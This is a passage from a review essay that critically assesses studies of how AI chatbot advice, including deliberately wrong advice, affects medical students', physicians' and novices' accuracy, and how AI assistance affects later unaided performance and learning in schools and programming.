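Teng and colleagues gave their misleading group only wrong explanations, but a real chatbot would not be wrong every time. Khanna and colleagues instead used GPT-4o's own mistakes. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China, gave each of them 15 cases, and asked them to choose one of five medications for each case. GPT-4o chose correctly in 73.4% of the 817 cases in the question bank. Working alone, the students answered 61.7% correctly on a separate set of ten questions from the same bank.

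For each case, students spread 100 points over the five medications by how likely they thought each was to be right, and did so again after seeing GPT-4o's advice. They earned more money when they put more points on the right medication. Half of the students saw only a recommendation, while the others also saw an explanation.

| Average points on the right medication, after advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
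|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o was right | 87.4 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o was wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 |

Explanations added 6.3 points when GPT-4o was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong. Because GPT-4o was right nearly three quarters of the time, explanations raised the average by about 3.3 points. The 6.3-point gain contradicts any general claim that correct explanations don't help medical students, although these students were further along in their training than those Teng and colleagues studied and were given questions they could often answer.

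Most of the harm came from the recommendation itself rather than the explanation. When students had put the right medication first and GPT-4o then recommended a wrong one, they left an average of 35.7 points on the right medication without an explanation and 21.3 with one. When students had started with a wrong choice and GPT-4o was right, they ended with an average of 74.6 points on the right medication without an explanation and 88.4 with one.

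A student can use good judgement and still give up a correct answer. Suppose a student has no idea which medication is right and puts 20 points on each. If an adviser who is right 73% of the time recommends one, the student should raise it to 73 points, even though this will sometimes lead to a wrong answer. Khanna and colleagues used Bayes' rule to apply this reasoning to every starting distribution and infer how accurate students thought GPT-4o was. When given explanations, students changed their minds as if it were 88% accurate in the cases where it was right and 79% accurate in those where it was wrong. They trusted it too much, but a little less when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

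In an exploratory analysis, Khanna and colleagues found that wrong explanations did the most harm to the more competent students who were appropriately unsure of themselves. These students lost 12.4 points when GPT-4o erred, while overconfident students with little competence gained 9.9 points overall from having explanations. Weak students may follow bad advice at least as readily, but they have fewer correct answers to lose, so the advice mainly replaces one wrong medication with another.

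*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ordinary classroom exercise. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, 185 second-year medical students who had not started clinical placements worked through a patient case. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot built into the exercise, and then ranked them again. Accuracy stayed the same for 94 students, improved for 65 and worsened for 26, so nearly three in ten of those whose accuracy changed ended up worse off.

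Students whose accuracy rose and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues see this as a sign that students couldn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful, which is consistent with automation bias. The evidence is modest, because students who changed their ranking would naturally report more influence, and those who made it worse presumably believed they were improving it. Students who started with low scores gained the most. This may partly be because low scores tend to rise on a second attempt anyway, which the study couldn't rule out without a comparison group that reconsidered the case without AI.

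Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied novices at two cybersecurity tasks. Thirty-four people used Llama 2 7B, a small model that was already dated by then, to help them judge whether emails were phishing (fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords or money). A group of 24, including a few people from the phishing task, used GPT-4 to help them look for intrusions in network traffic records. Most participants had a master's degree or doctorate, but nobody in the intrusion task was a professional security analyst or had hands-on experience of that task.

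In the intrusion task, people working with GPT-4 caught 75% of the intrusions, while people alone caught 59% and GPT-4 alone caught half. Across both tasks, participants changed a wrong first answer to match correct AI advice in 28 cases and ignored correct advice in 14. They abandoned a correct first answer for wrong advice in only eight cases, three in the phishing task and five in the intrusion task.

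Eight is a small number partly because the AI was seldom wrong. According to the percentages Tariq and colleagues report, GPT-4 gave an incorrect classification in about six of 48 intrusion sessions and was inconclusive in another 15. If participants gave up a correct answer in five of those six sessions, they did very little to resist its errors, but the numbers are too small to give a reliable rate.

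The wording of the advice also mattered. In the phishing task, participants' odds of following the AI were nearly five times as high when it gave a definite verdict as when it hedged. Tariq and colleagues found that confident wording made participants more willing to accept advice even when it was wrong, and that participants sometimes ignored cautious advice that was right.

They also randomly assigned some of the phishing group to judge three emails with the AI first and then three alone. These participants continued to improve after the AI was gone, which Tariq and colleagues take as a sign that it taught them something. But nobody judged all six emails without AI, so practice on the first three could have produced the same improvement. A test on three more emails a few minutes later is also weak evidence of lasting skill.

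In an older physics study, by Krupp and colleagues (2023), nearly half of the solutions students produced with ChatGPT were wrong, but the students thought they were correct. That figure depends both on how often ChatGPT led students to a wrong solution and on how often they failed to notice. Current models solve exercises of this kind far more reliably, so the figure is out of date. It also doesn't show what share of the errors students missed, which could be as high today as it was then.

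Results can also vary within one subject. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) reports a user study in which chatbot answers to multiple-choice questions helped computer science students on some tasks and hindered them on others. The study was too small to establish when the answers help and when they hinder.

### How far experience and training protect people

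If beginners accept wrong advice because they lack knowledge, experienced people should be better at rejecting it. Several medical studies support this. The clearest estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, with made-up suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

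| Experience of radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were correct. A supervisor who saw only those cases would have concluded that the inexperienced radiologists were about as good as the very experienced ones. The difference appeared only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the very experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right.

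Students in two other studies showed the same weakness. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, correct AI feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 percentage points, almost the same as for all participants (13.4). Incorrect feedback lowered it by 9.6 points, twice the drop for all participants (4.8). *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used a measure on which a score above 1 means that the AI misleads people towards the wrong diagnosis. For ear infections, medical students scored 1.4, and the score fell steadily with experience, to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of practice. These studies used image-reading or made-up systems, so they are better evidence about how people respond to wrong advice than about chatbots.

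A study of skin disease by Xu and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, used explanations written by a language model. Its nearly 800 participants ranged from members of the public to primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the explanations improved the public's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady despite bad advice, while medical students deferred to it noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu argues that experts test what they read against what they already know, whereas less experienced people treat the explanation as part of the evidence. The physicians were less resistant to bad advice when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

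Pitts and colleagues' programming experiment seems to contradict this, since students who knew more about programming accepted about as many faulty suggestions as the others. A likely reason is that the 50 undergraduates differed much less in experience than a medical student and a doctor with 11 years in practice do. A term or two of extra study may not be enough to help a student notice errors.

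Training people about AI might offer quicker protection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians licensed in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, along with conventional medical sources. Half of the physicians had access to unmodified recommendations, while the other half had access to recommendations with deliberate errors inserted by the researchers in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the recommendations.

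Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Physicians with access to the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

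The trial shows that physicians can still over-rely on AI after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Evidence about trained students is limited and not encouraging. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites work by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with 56% accuracy after specific training. If each judgement was yes or no, that is little better than chance.

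Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that the result resembles the known effect of any wrong information on diagnosis. This is a fair objection to the term "automation bias", which implies that people give a suggestion extra weight because it comes from a machine. To show that, researchers would have to give some physicians the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, which Qazi and colleagues did not do. They also had no group that worked without advice. The 14-point difference is therefore between physicians who received partly wrong advice and physicians who received the unmodified recommendations, and part of it may exist because those recommendations helped the second group.

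The objection is more relevant to what teachers should do than to whether learners are at risk. If any wrong information has this effect, the general habits that medical schools already teach, such as listing alternative diagnoses and looking for findings that don't fit, may protect students as much as lessons about language models. But AI probably changes how often students encounter wrong information. A student can ask a chatbot about every case in a textbook and get an explanation tailored to each one, with no colleague present to disagree.

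### Warnings and confidence signals

The easiest protection to add is a warning, and many chatbots display one permanently. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three deliberately ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw a message, presented as ChatGPT's, that explained why the other was correct. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their answers 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

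The students in this trial may have trusted the AI too little. Their weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards an adviser's answer, averaged 0.15, about half the average in earlier research on advice in general. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's point, because these students gave no special authority to a message with ChatGPT's name on it. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that trust was already so low that a warning couldn't lower it further.

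Committing to an answer first may have helped keep the rate of switching low, but it clearly isn't enough when the AI seems to have information the student lacks. The students in Wuhan also answered first, and they still moved most of their points away from the right medication when GPT-4o disagreed. The cases may explain the difference. Kıyak and colleagues wrote theirs so that the evidence supported both diagnoses, and a student who can already see the argument for the other side has less reason to change after reading it.

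*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings can reduce reliance on an AI's wrong suggestions. Participants classified images of tissue samples for a fictitious disease by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were systematically wrong for some samples. In the experiment with 175 university students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and biases also made participants less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

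These warnings probably worked because participants who became suspicious could check the answer in seconds by looking at the image to see which colour was in the majority. A student who doubts a diagnosis, however, may be unable to check it without the knowledge that the case was supposed to teach. Even in the easy colour task, participants who had AI help and a warning made more errors than people who worked without AI.

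In an earlier experiment, Vicente and Matute had found that participants kept making the AI's systematic mistake after its help had ended. For a student, this would be worse than a single wrong answer, because the student would have learned a wrong rule.

A more informative alternative to a fixed warning is to show how confident the AI is in each answer. Khanna and colleagues tried this by showing some students GPT-4o's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one medication and 30% for another. They conclude that this made matters worse, because explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when GPT-4o was wrong, compared with 3.1 points when students saw a single recommendation. But those are the effects of adding an explanation, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The final scores suggest that the probabilities gave some protection:

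| Average points on the right medication when GPT-4o was wrong | Single recommendation | Two choices with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 10.4 | 18.2 |
| With explanation | 7.3 | 11.6 |

Students who saw probabilities did better after wrong advice in both rows, but about three or four points worse when GPT-4o was right, which was most of the time. The probabilities seem to have made students follow the AI less in general, without helping them much to recognise when it was wrong.

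Qazi and colleagues designed a stronger version for a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, a nudge that combined a cue about the AI's accuracy with colour-coded confidence signals. However well it works for doctors, it has limits in teaching. A physician who sees that an answer is doubtful can draw on years of practice to replace it, but a beginner may not know how to correct it. The colours also have to be right, because a signal of high confidence beside a wrong answer gives a student another reason to accept it. And a student who checks only the answers that the software marks as doubtful doesn't practise spotting doubtful answers unaided, which is part of learning to diagnose.

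### What changes as models make fewer mistakes

Most of these experiments used models that are now well out of date, or errors that researchers had planted. The number of errors a student accepts depends on both the AI's error rate and the student's over-reliance rate. If a student asks 200 questions of an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time, and accepts 60% of its errors, the student ends up with 30 false answers. With a better model that is wrong only 2% of the time, the same student could become more trusting, accept 90% of its errors, and still end up with fewer than four false answers.

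Explanations also help more on average as models become more accurate. If the effects Khanna and colleagues measured stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy with any model that was right more than about 44% of the time, and the average gain would grow from 3.3 points to about six with a model that was right 98% of the time. Khanna and colleagues, however, expect better models to write more persuasive explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones, so that each remaining error does more harm. Their experiment used only one model and couldn't test this, but even a large increase in the harm per error would not outweigh such a steep fall in the number of errors.

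The errors that remain will probably be harder for students to notice. Developers and users can easily find and report obvious errors, such as an AI rejecting 0.30€ as an answer or inventing fish in a table about cats and dogs. A subtly wrong account of a statistical concept can go unnoticed much longer. Asking the same AI to check may not help, since students in a data science course missed errors that the AI had also missed. Students will also have less reason to look for errors, because after 49 correct answers in a row, checking the fiftieth will seem like a waste of time.

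It is often sensible for a student who only needs the answer to defer to a model that is nearly always right. But medical students also need to be able to diagnose without help. In Teng and colleagues' trial and in Wuhan, students earned their scores with the AI's advice in front of them, so those scores can't show whether they could diagnose without it.

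## Practising with an assistant and then working alone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues report three randomized trials that tested how well people work alone just after using an AI. The participants were 1,222 US adults recruited through Prolific.

In Experiment 1, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The first few took one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and the hardest took three, such as ((1/2 + 1/3) × 3/4) ÷ 2/5. For the first 12 problems, 191 randomly chosen participants had an assistant in a sidebar. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. Participants had been told in the instructions that they wouldn't have the assistant for every problem, but it disappeared without warning before the last three. The other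 163 participants did all 15 problems alone. Both groups saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, could skip any problem, and earned a flat fee whatever their score.

All three experiments ended with three unaided problems:

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2 (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
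| Experiment 3 (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

### How much of the gap to believe

The 17-point gap in Experiment 1 is hard to trust because of how Liu and colleagues decided whose results to count. To make sure everybody could do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. A control who couldn't do fractions was therefore dropped, while an equally weak person with the AI could stay in by copying its answers. After this exclusion and an attention check, 97% of the AI group remained but only 74% of the controls.

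This flaw could explain the whole gap. If people who would have failed alone were equally common in both groups, they made up about 44 of the 185 remaining AI users. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the other 141 solved about 75%, the same as the controls. If the 44 solved a quarter of the problems, the other 141 were still about seven points behind the controls.

Experiment 2, with 667 people, corrected the flaw. Everybody began with three one-step problems without help, and the researchers excluded anyone who solved none of them or failed an attention check. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, 12% with AI and 13% without. This time the control group also had a sidebar with worked solutions to the opening problems, which disappeared before the final three problems so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap in solve rates shrank to six percentage points,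 or 0.2 standard deviations, but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not. Among people who had solved all the opening problems, the gap in solve rates was similar, at 78% against 85%.

Some imbalances remain. The instructions urged only the controls to take their time and use pen and paper, and invited the AI group to ask for hints, answers or solutions. Controls who took out a pen for practice would still have had it for the final problems, which could raise their scores even if using AI had no after-effect. One final problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice, and another contained the same sum, 2/3 + 1/4. Some controls may have remembered working out that sum without having become better at fractions.

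Experiment 3 avoided the problem of repeated questions. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts that disagreed on a topic, such as whether esports are a sport, and chose how one text's author would respond to the other text. They answered one question alone, five with or without GPT-5, and three more alone. The final questions were about new topics (bus lanes, library fines and Roman concrete), and the AI group's solve rate was still 13 points lower than the controls'. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. Once again, though, the instructions encouraged only the controls to take their time.

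The three experiments make it likely that 10 or 15 minutes with an AI lowers people's performance immediately afterwards. For arithmetic, six points is a much better estimate of the loss than 17.

### People who asked for answers

At the end of Experiment 2, the AI group reported how they had mainly used the assistant. The scores below for the opening problems are approximate and are derived from the changes Liu and colleagues report.

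| Main use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved, opening problems | Solved, final problems | Skipped, final problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Controls | – | 76% | 77% | 7% |

People who asked the AI for answers started level with the controls and ended 12 points behind them, while those who asked for hints finished about level. Asking for answers may not have caused the drop, because participants chose how to use the AI, and three easy problems are a crude check on whether the groups were alike beforehand. They are especially poor at detecting differences in motivation, since people skipped only 1% or 2% of them. Someone with little interest in fractions and a guaranteed fee might do the easy problems, ask for the answers to the hard ones, and skip problems once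 the AI was unavailable. The lack of interest would then explain both the requests and the skipping.

The participants who never used the AI provide good evidence that self-selection mattered. They practised alone, as the controls did, but solved 89% of the final problems, while the controls solved 77%. The AI is unlikely to have caused this difference, so these participants were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Their 12-point advantage over the controls is as large as the deficit of the people who asked for answers.

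Self-selection can't explain everything, because the researchers assigned access at random and the AI group as a whole still lost six points. The people who asked for answers must have lost about ten points if access did no harm to those who ignored the assistant or asked for hints, or six if it harmed everyone equally. To find out whether asking for answers does more damage than asking for hints, researchers have to assign the kind of help at random, as in the Turkish school trial.

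### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, watched screen recordings of nearly all their participants, so they could describe how people used the AI in much more detail. They gave 52 software developers two tasks in Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a website. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle missing ones.

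All participants had written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for the tasks. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had told them to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The widely quoted figure of "17% lower" refers to this gap of 17 percentage points. In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. With only 52 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes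 sooner on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | How they used the AI | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 24 | 86% |
| Code with explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 24 | 68% |
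| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 22 | 65% |
| Delegation | 4 | Had it write everything | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 22 | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | 4 | Asked it again and again to check or fix their code | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. This difference is much larger than the one in Contractor and Reyes's experiment between students who asked for explanations and students who had AI generate text.

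The two people with the highest average first had the AI write the code, like the four who delegated, and differed only in asking about it afterwards. Follow-up questions are easy for teachers to recommend, but two people are too few to show that asking them caused the higher average. Those who asked may have been more curious about Trio or have known more about related libraries.

Nine participants pasted the AI's code and nine typed it out by hand, and their quiz scores were similar. Typing it out took longer, but it evidently didn't require them to think about what the code did.

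### What happened to debugging

The quiz gap was largest on debugging questions, where participants had to find what was wrong with a piece of code, and smallest on questions that asked them to read code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the AI group had fewer errors to deal with, a median of one per person compared with three in the control group. Some of the control group's errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, Python gives a warning if a programmer calls an asynchronous function and forgets to tell the program to wait for it. To get rid of the warning, the programmer has to learn how waiting works, which the quiz also tested.

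The participants who repeatedly asked the AI to debug their code don't easily fit this explanation. They spent the longest on the tasks and dealt with many errors, but they had the lowest scores. If errors do teach debugging, it is probably because learners work out the cause, which these participants left to the AI. The breakdown by question type was exploratory (the researchers hadn't committed to it in advance), so the debugging result is less secure than the overall gap.

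Programmers need debugging skills to check an AI's work. The medical students who followed misleading explanations lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors. A programmer who learns a library by delegating to an AI may be in the same position and depend on the AI to find its own mistakes.

### Were the two groups too different to compare?

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a blog post from February 2026, argues that the experiment can't show whether AI impairs learning because the two groups worked under such different conditions. Participants did the tasks on a website for job interviews, apparently without the code completion that programmers normally have. The AI could make up for this in one group, so in the post's view the researchers compared working with tools to working without them. The post also argues that a time limit and poorer tools put the controls under more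 stress. In an earlier pilot, only 60% of the controls had finished both tasks in time, compared with 90% of the AI group, because several controls struggled with basic Python syntax.

The controls were better equipped than this suggests. They had web search, and after the pilot the researchers gave everyone hints on the syntax that had caused trouble. Four of the 26 controls in the main study still failed to finish the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. But these disadvantages should have lowered the controls' quiz scores, since people who run out of time have less chance to learn what the task was meant to teach. The controls still scored higher than the AI group, so unfair treatment of the controls is a poor explanation for the result.

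The objection is more convincing as a limit on what the result means. A bare editor makes programmers look up details that code completion would normally fill in, and some of the controls' learning may have come from that. The gap might have been smaller if they had used their ordinary tools. The gap was 1.7 standard deviations in the pilot, before the researchers added syntax hints, and 0.74 in the main study. This is consistent with the gap widening when the controls have a harder time, though a pilot with 20 people gives only a rough estimate. The instruction to hurry also gave AI users a strong reason to delegate. A developer with a free afternoon to learn Trio might use the same assistant quite differently.

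The review argues that an effect of this size is implausible and would be obvious in everyday life if it were real. However, the experiment is compatible with a much smaller effect. People also rarely take a quiz after finishing code in ordinary work, so a loss of understanding could go unnoticed until something breaks.

### The timing of the quiz

Another complaint is that people took the quiz just after finishing the tasks. sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* (2026) asks how they would have done four hours, a day or a week later, and points out that recalling facts about a library isn't the same as being able to use it.

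*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI with 26 who worked without it. The students with AI scored 89% on the programming tasks, and the others scored 69%. On a retention quiz at the end of the session, the students with AI did 0.71 standard deviations worse, and the gap was the same 48 hours later. Twelve of them couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the students without AI. This is weak evidence about understanding, because code is easier to recall for people who wrote it themselves. The students without AI also spent almost twice as long on one of the tasks, so they had more time to learn.

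Some evidence also covers a longer period. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Neither study tested whether people could build something with what they had learned, which is what a developer needs to do. Giving participants a related task a week later, as sicpers.info suggests, would test that better than any quiz.

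Sicpers.info also suggests that less experienced developers worked much faster with AI and scored no worse on the quiz. Only four people in the experiment had one to three years of coding experience, two in each group, which is too few to support a conclusion either way.

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that delegating means learning less, but disputes the conclusion that AI saves no time. He calculates that the AI users were 25% faster when people who retyped code they could have pasted are excluded. He adds that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall by completing more tasks. Someone who learns three quarters as much per task would need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. A professional with plenty of varied work could do that. But the four developers who delegated everything took only about 15% less time than the controls,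 and their quiz scores were about 40% lower. Students also have a fixed set of assignments, and many would spend the time saved on something else.

### Logic puzzles with help at a price

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) changed what the AI cost to influence how much people used it. The 124 participants had degrees and were 40 years old on average. In each puzzle, they had to find the only order of six objects that satisfied five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, and then alone again.

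Participants could get help by clicking a button that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. They earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request, depending on their group, while the control group had no help. Points were worth money, including in the final phase. The "AI" was a simple program that was always right and explained nothing, so the experiment covers only one use of a chatbot, getting pieces of an answer.

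| | No help | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain in correct positions per minute, first phase to last | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

Wu and colleagues found weak evidence that people improved less when help was cheaper, as one would expect if help gets in the way of learning. They used a lenient test, and by the usual standard the difference in improvement between cheap help and no help could be due to chance. The clearest difference was in speed. In the last phase, all the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been given cheap help took around 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who had never had any.

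The researchers also found that participants who spent more of their time thinking alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests was unrelated to improvement. In their statistical model, an extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. This suggests that someone who asks for help five times after a real attempt may learn more than someone who asks three times immediately.

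Self-selection is a problem here too, because the patient participants may have been better learners anyway. The estimate is also very uncertain, and its range only just excludes zero.

When Wu and colleagues predicted people's final performance from how they did in the middle phase, they overestimated those who had used the AI and underestimated those who hadn't. Whatever the cause, a teacher who judges students by assisted coursework is likely to make the same mistake.

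### Why people do worse afterwards

The simplest explanation is that people who let the AI do the work missed practice. This explains the programming results well, since the AI group dealt with fewer errors and then did worst at debugging. It also fits the slower puzzle solvers and the gap among programming students that remained after two days. It fits the reading experiment less well, because answering five questions alone seems unlikely to improve adults' reading enough for them to gain 13 points on people who had help.

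Liu and colleagues emphasise persistence, the willingness to keep trying when a problem is hard. They treat skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability, because wrong answers weren't penalised. But someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions might also skip. Skipping also explains only part of the gap between the groups. Even if the AI group had skipped no more often than the controls and had solved every extra problem they attempted, about half of the gap would remain in each of the three experiments. Some of that remainder could still reflect low effort, because people can also give up by entering a careless answer.

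In the puzzle study, participants earned money for correct answers after the help was removed. Those who had got used to cheap help didn't become less accurate, and they spent longer on each puzzle. They seem more likely to have lacked practice than to have stopped trying. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, paid everyone the same fee, so giving up did not reduce their participants' pay. AI use may reduce persistence mainly when people have little reason to persist.

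One possible reason people give up sooner is that using an assistant changes how hard they expect the work to be. After an assistant has dealt with a problem in seconds, two minutes of working it out on paper may feel unreasonably slow, though it would have seemed normal before. Liu and colleagues compare this to the way people get used to improvements in their lives and then take them for granted. They suggest that each use of the AI makes unaided work seem more of a burden, which makes the next use more attractive. They also propose that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of, and so give up on problems they could have solved.

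These are hypotheses, and the experiments offer little direct evidence for them. Shen and Tamkin came closest to testing them by asking people to rate the difficulty of each stage. The AI users found the programming tasks easier than the controls did, but both groups found the quiz about equally hard. If the AI had changed its users' expectations, they might have found the quiz harder than the controls did. But a quiz is a different activity from programming, and people may not compare the two. A more ordinary possibility is that participants resented losing a helpful tool halfway through. The controls in Experiment 2 lost a sidebar too, but it contained only three solved examples they had already seen.

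The explanations differ in how long the effect should last. Expectations and annoyance could return to normal overnight, but learners who missed practice would still need to make up for it. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, so they couldn't tell a brief slump from a lasting loss. A repeat of their experiment could distinguish between the explanations fairly cheaply by testing half the participants a day later, paying some of them for correct answers, and recording how long everyone tried before skipping. Until somebody does that, missed practice has the best support, because it is the only explanation that also accounts for the slower puzzle solvers and the programmers' trouble with debugging.

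## Months of self-chosen AI use in schools and university courses

If learners lose skill because they miss practice, the losses should be larger after months of AI use than after 15 minutes. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, looked for such losses in the records of 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary pupils in one county in central China. The pupils found chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek on their own and were not told how to use them. The share who used one rose from almost none in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025.

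The local education bureau supplied the marks. Every month, pupils sat closed-book exams in seven or nine subjects. They also downloaded weekly homework from an online platform and uploaded their answers, so the platform recorded how long each assignment took. The data span 30 months, but they cover only each pupil's time at their current school. Records are therefore long for the 8,466 pupils in grades 9 and 12 and shorter than a year for seventh-graders.

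In late June 2025, the bureau asked pupils when they had first used AI. Strömberg and colleagues grouped users by the month they started, compared each group's change in scores with the change among pupils who never used AI, and averaged the results. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI, users' and non-users' scores would have changed by the same amount.

| Effect of taking up AI | All users, on average since starting | Once the effect had fully developed |
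|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +11% | +18% (after 6–10 months) |
| Time per assignment | −12 minutes | −19 minutes, from 64 to 45 (after 6–10 months) |
| Monthly exam score | −13% | −20% (after 6–10 months) |
| High-school entrance exam | −7% | −24% (after two years or more) |
| College entrance exam | −7% | −18% (after two years or more) |

The percentages are relative to the average for pupils not using AI, so a 20% loss means scoring 80 instead of 100. The large entrance-exam losses apply only to pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier, when it was still rare. These exams cover several years of work, and most users had learned much of it before they had a chatbot. The estimates are also less reliable than those for the monthly exams, because the data include only one or two entrance exams per pupil, too few to check whether the groups' scores had been moving in parallel.

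Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by 9.9% by June 2025. Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* overstates this result by describing scores as falling by 20% while AI spread through the schools. The average fell by less than that because a fifth of pupils didn't use AI and many others had only just begun. The fall was only 3.4% over the first two school years, which may be why schools were slow to react.

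### Could something else explain the losses?

The start dates are a weakness, since pupils reported them in a single survey, in some cases more than two years later. Teachers told pupils to look up the registration date in their AI apps, but nobody knows how many did. If many pupils had given a date that was too late, their exam scores would have started falling before that date, but they did not. Some pupils may have given the date they opened an account but started using it seriously months later. This would make the loss seem to develop slowly, and it did take about six months to develop. Such an error would distort the timing of the loss but not its eventual size. Some pupils may also have hidden their AI use from a survey that their own teachers sent, which would put users in the comparison group and make the loss look smaller than it was.

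Before the users took up AI, their exam averages and those of the non-users differed by only about 0.2% and moved in parallel, and the two groups had similar family backgrounds. Pupils who avoid a tool that four in five of their classmates use might still be unusual in other ways, but when Strömberg and colleagues added pupils who had not yet started using AI to the comparison group, the estimated loss was still 20%. To check whether teachers had changed their exams to suit classes full of AI users, they also looked at county-wide exams, where every school used the same papers, and found a loss of 23%.

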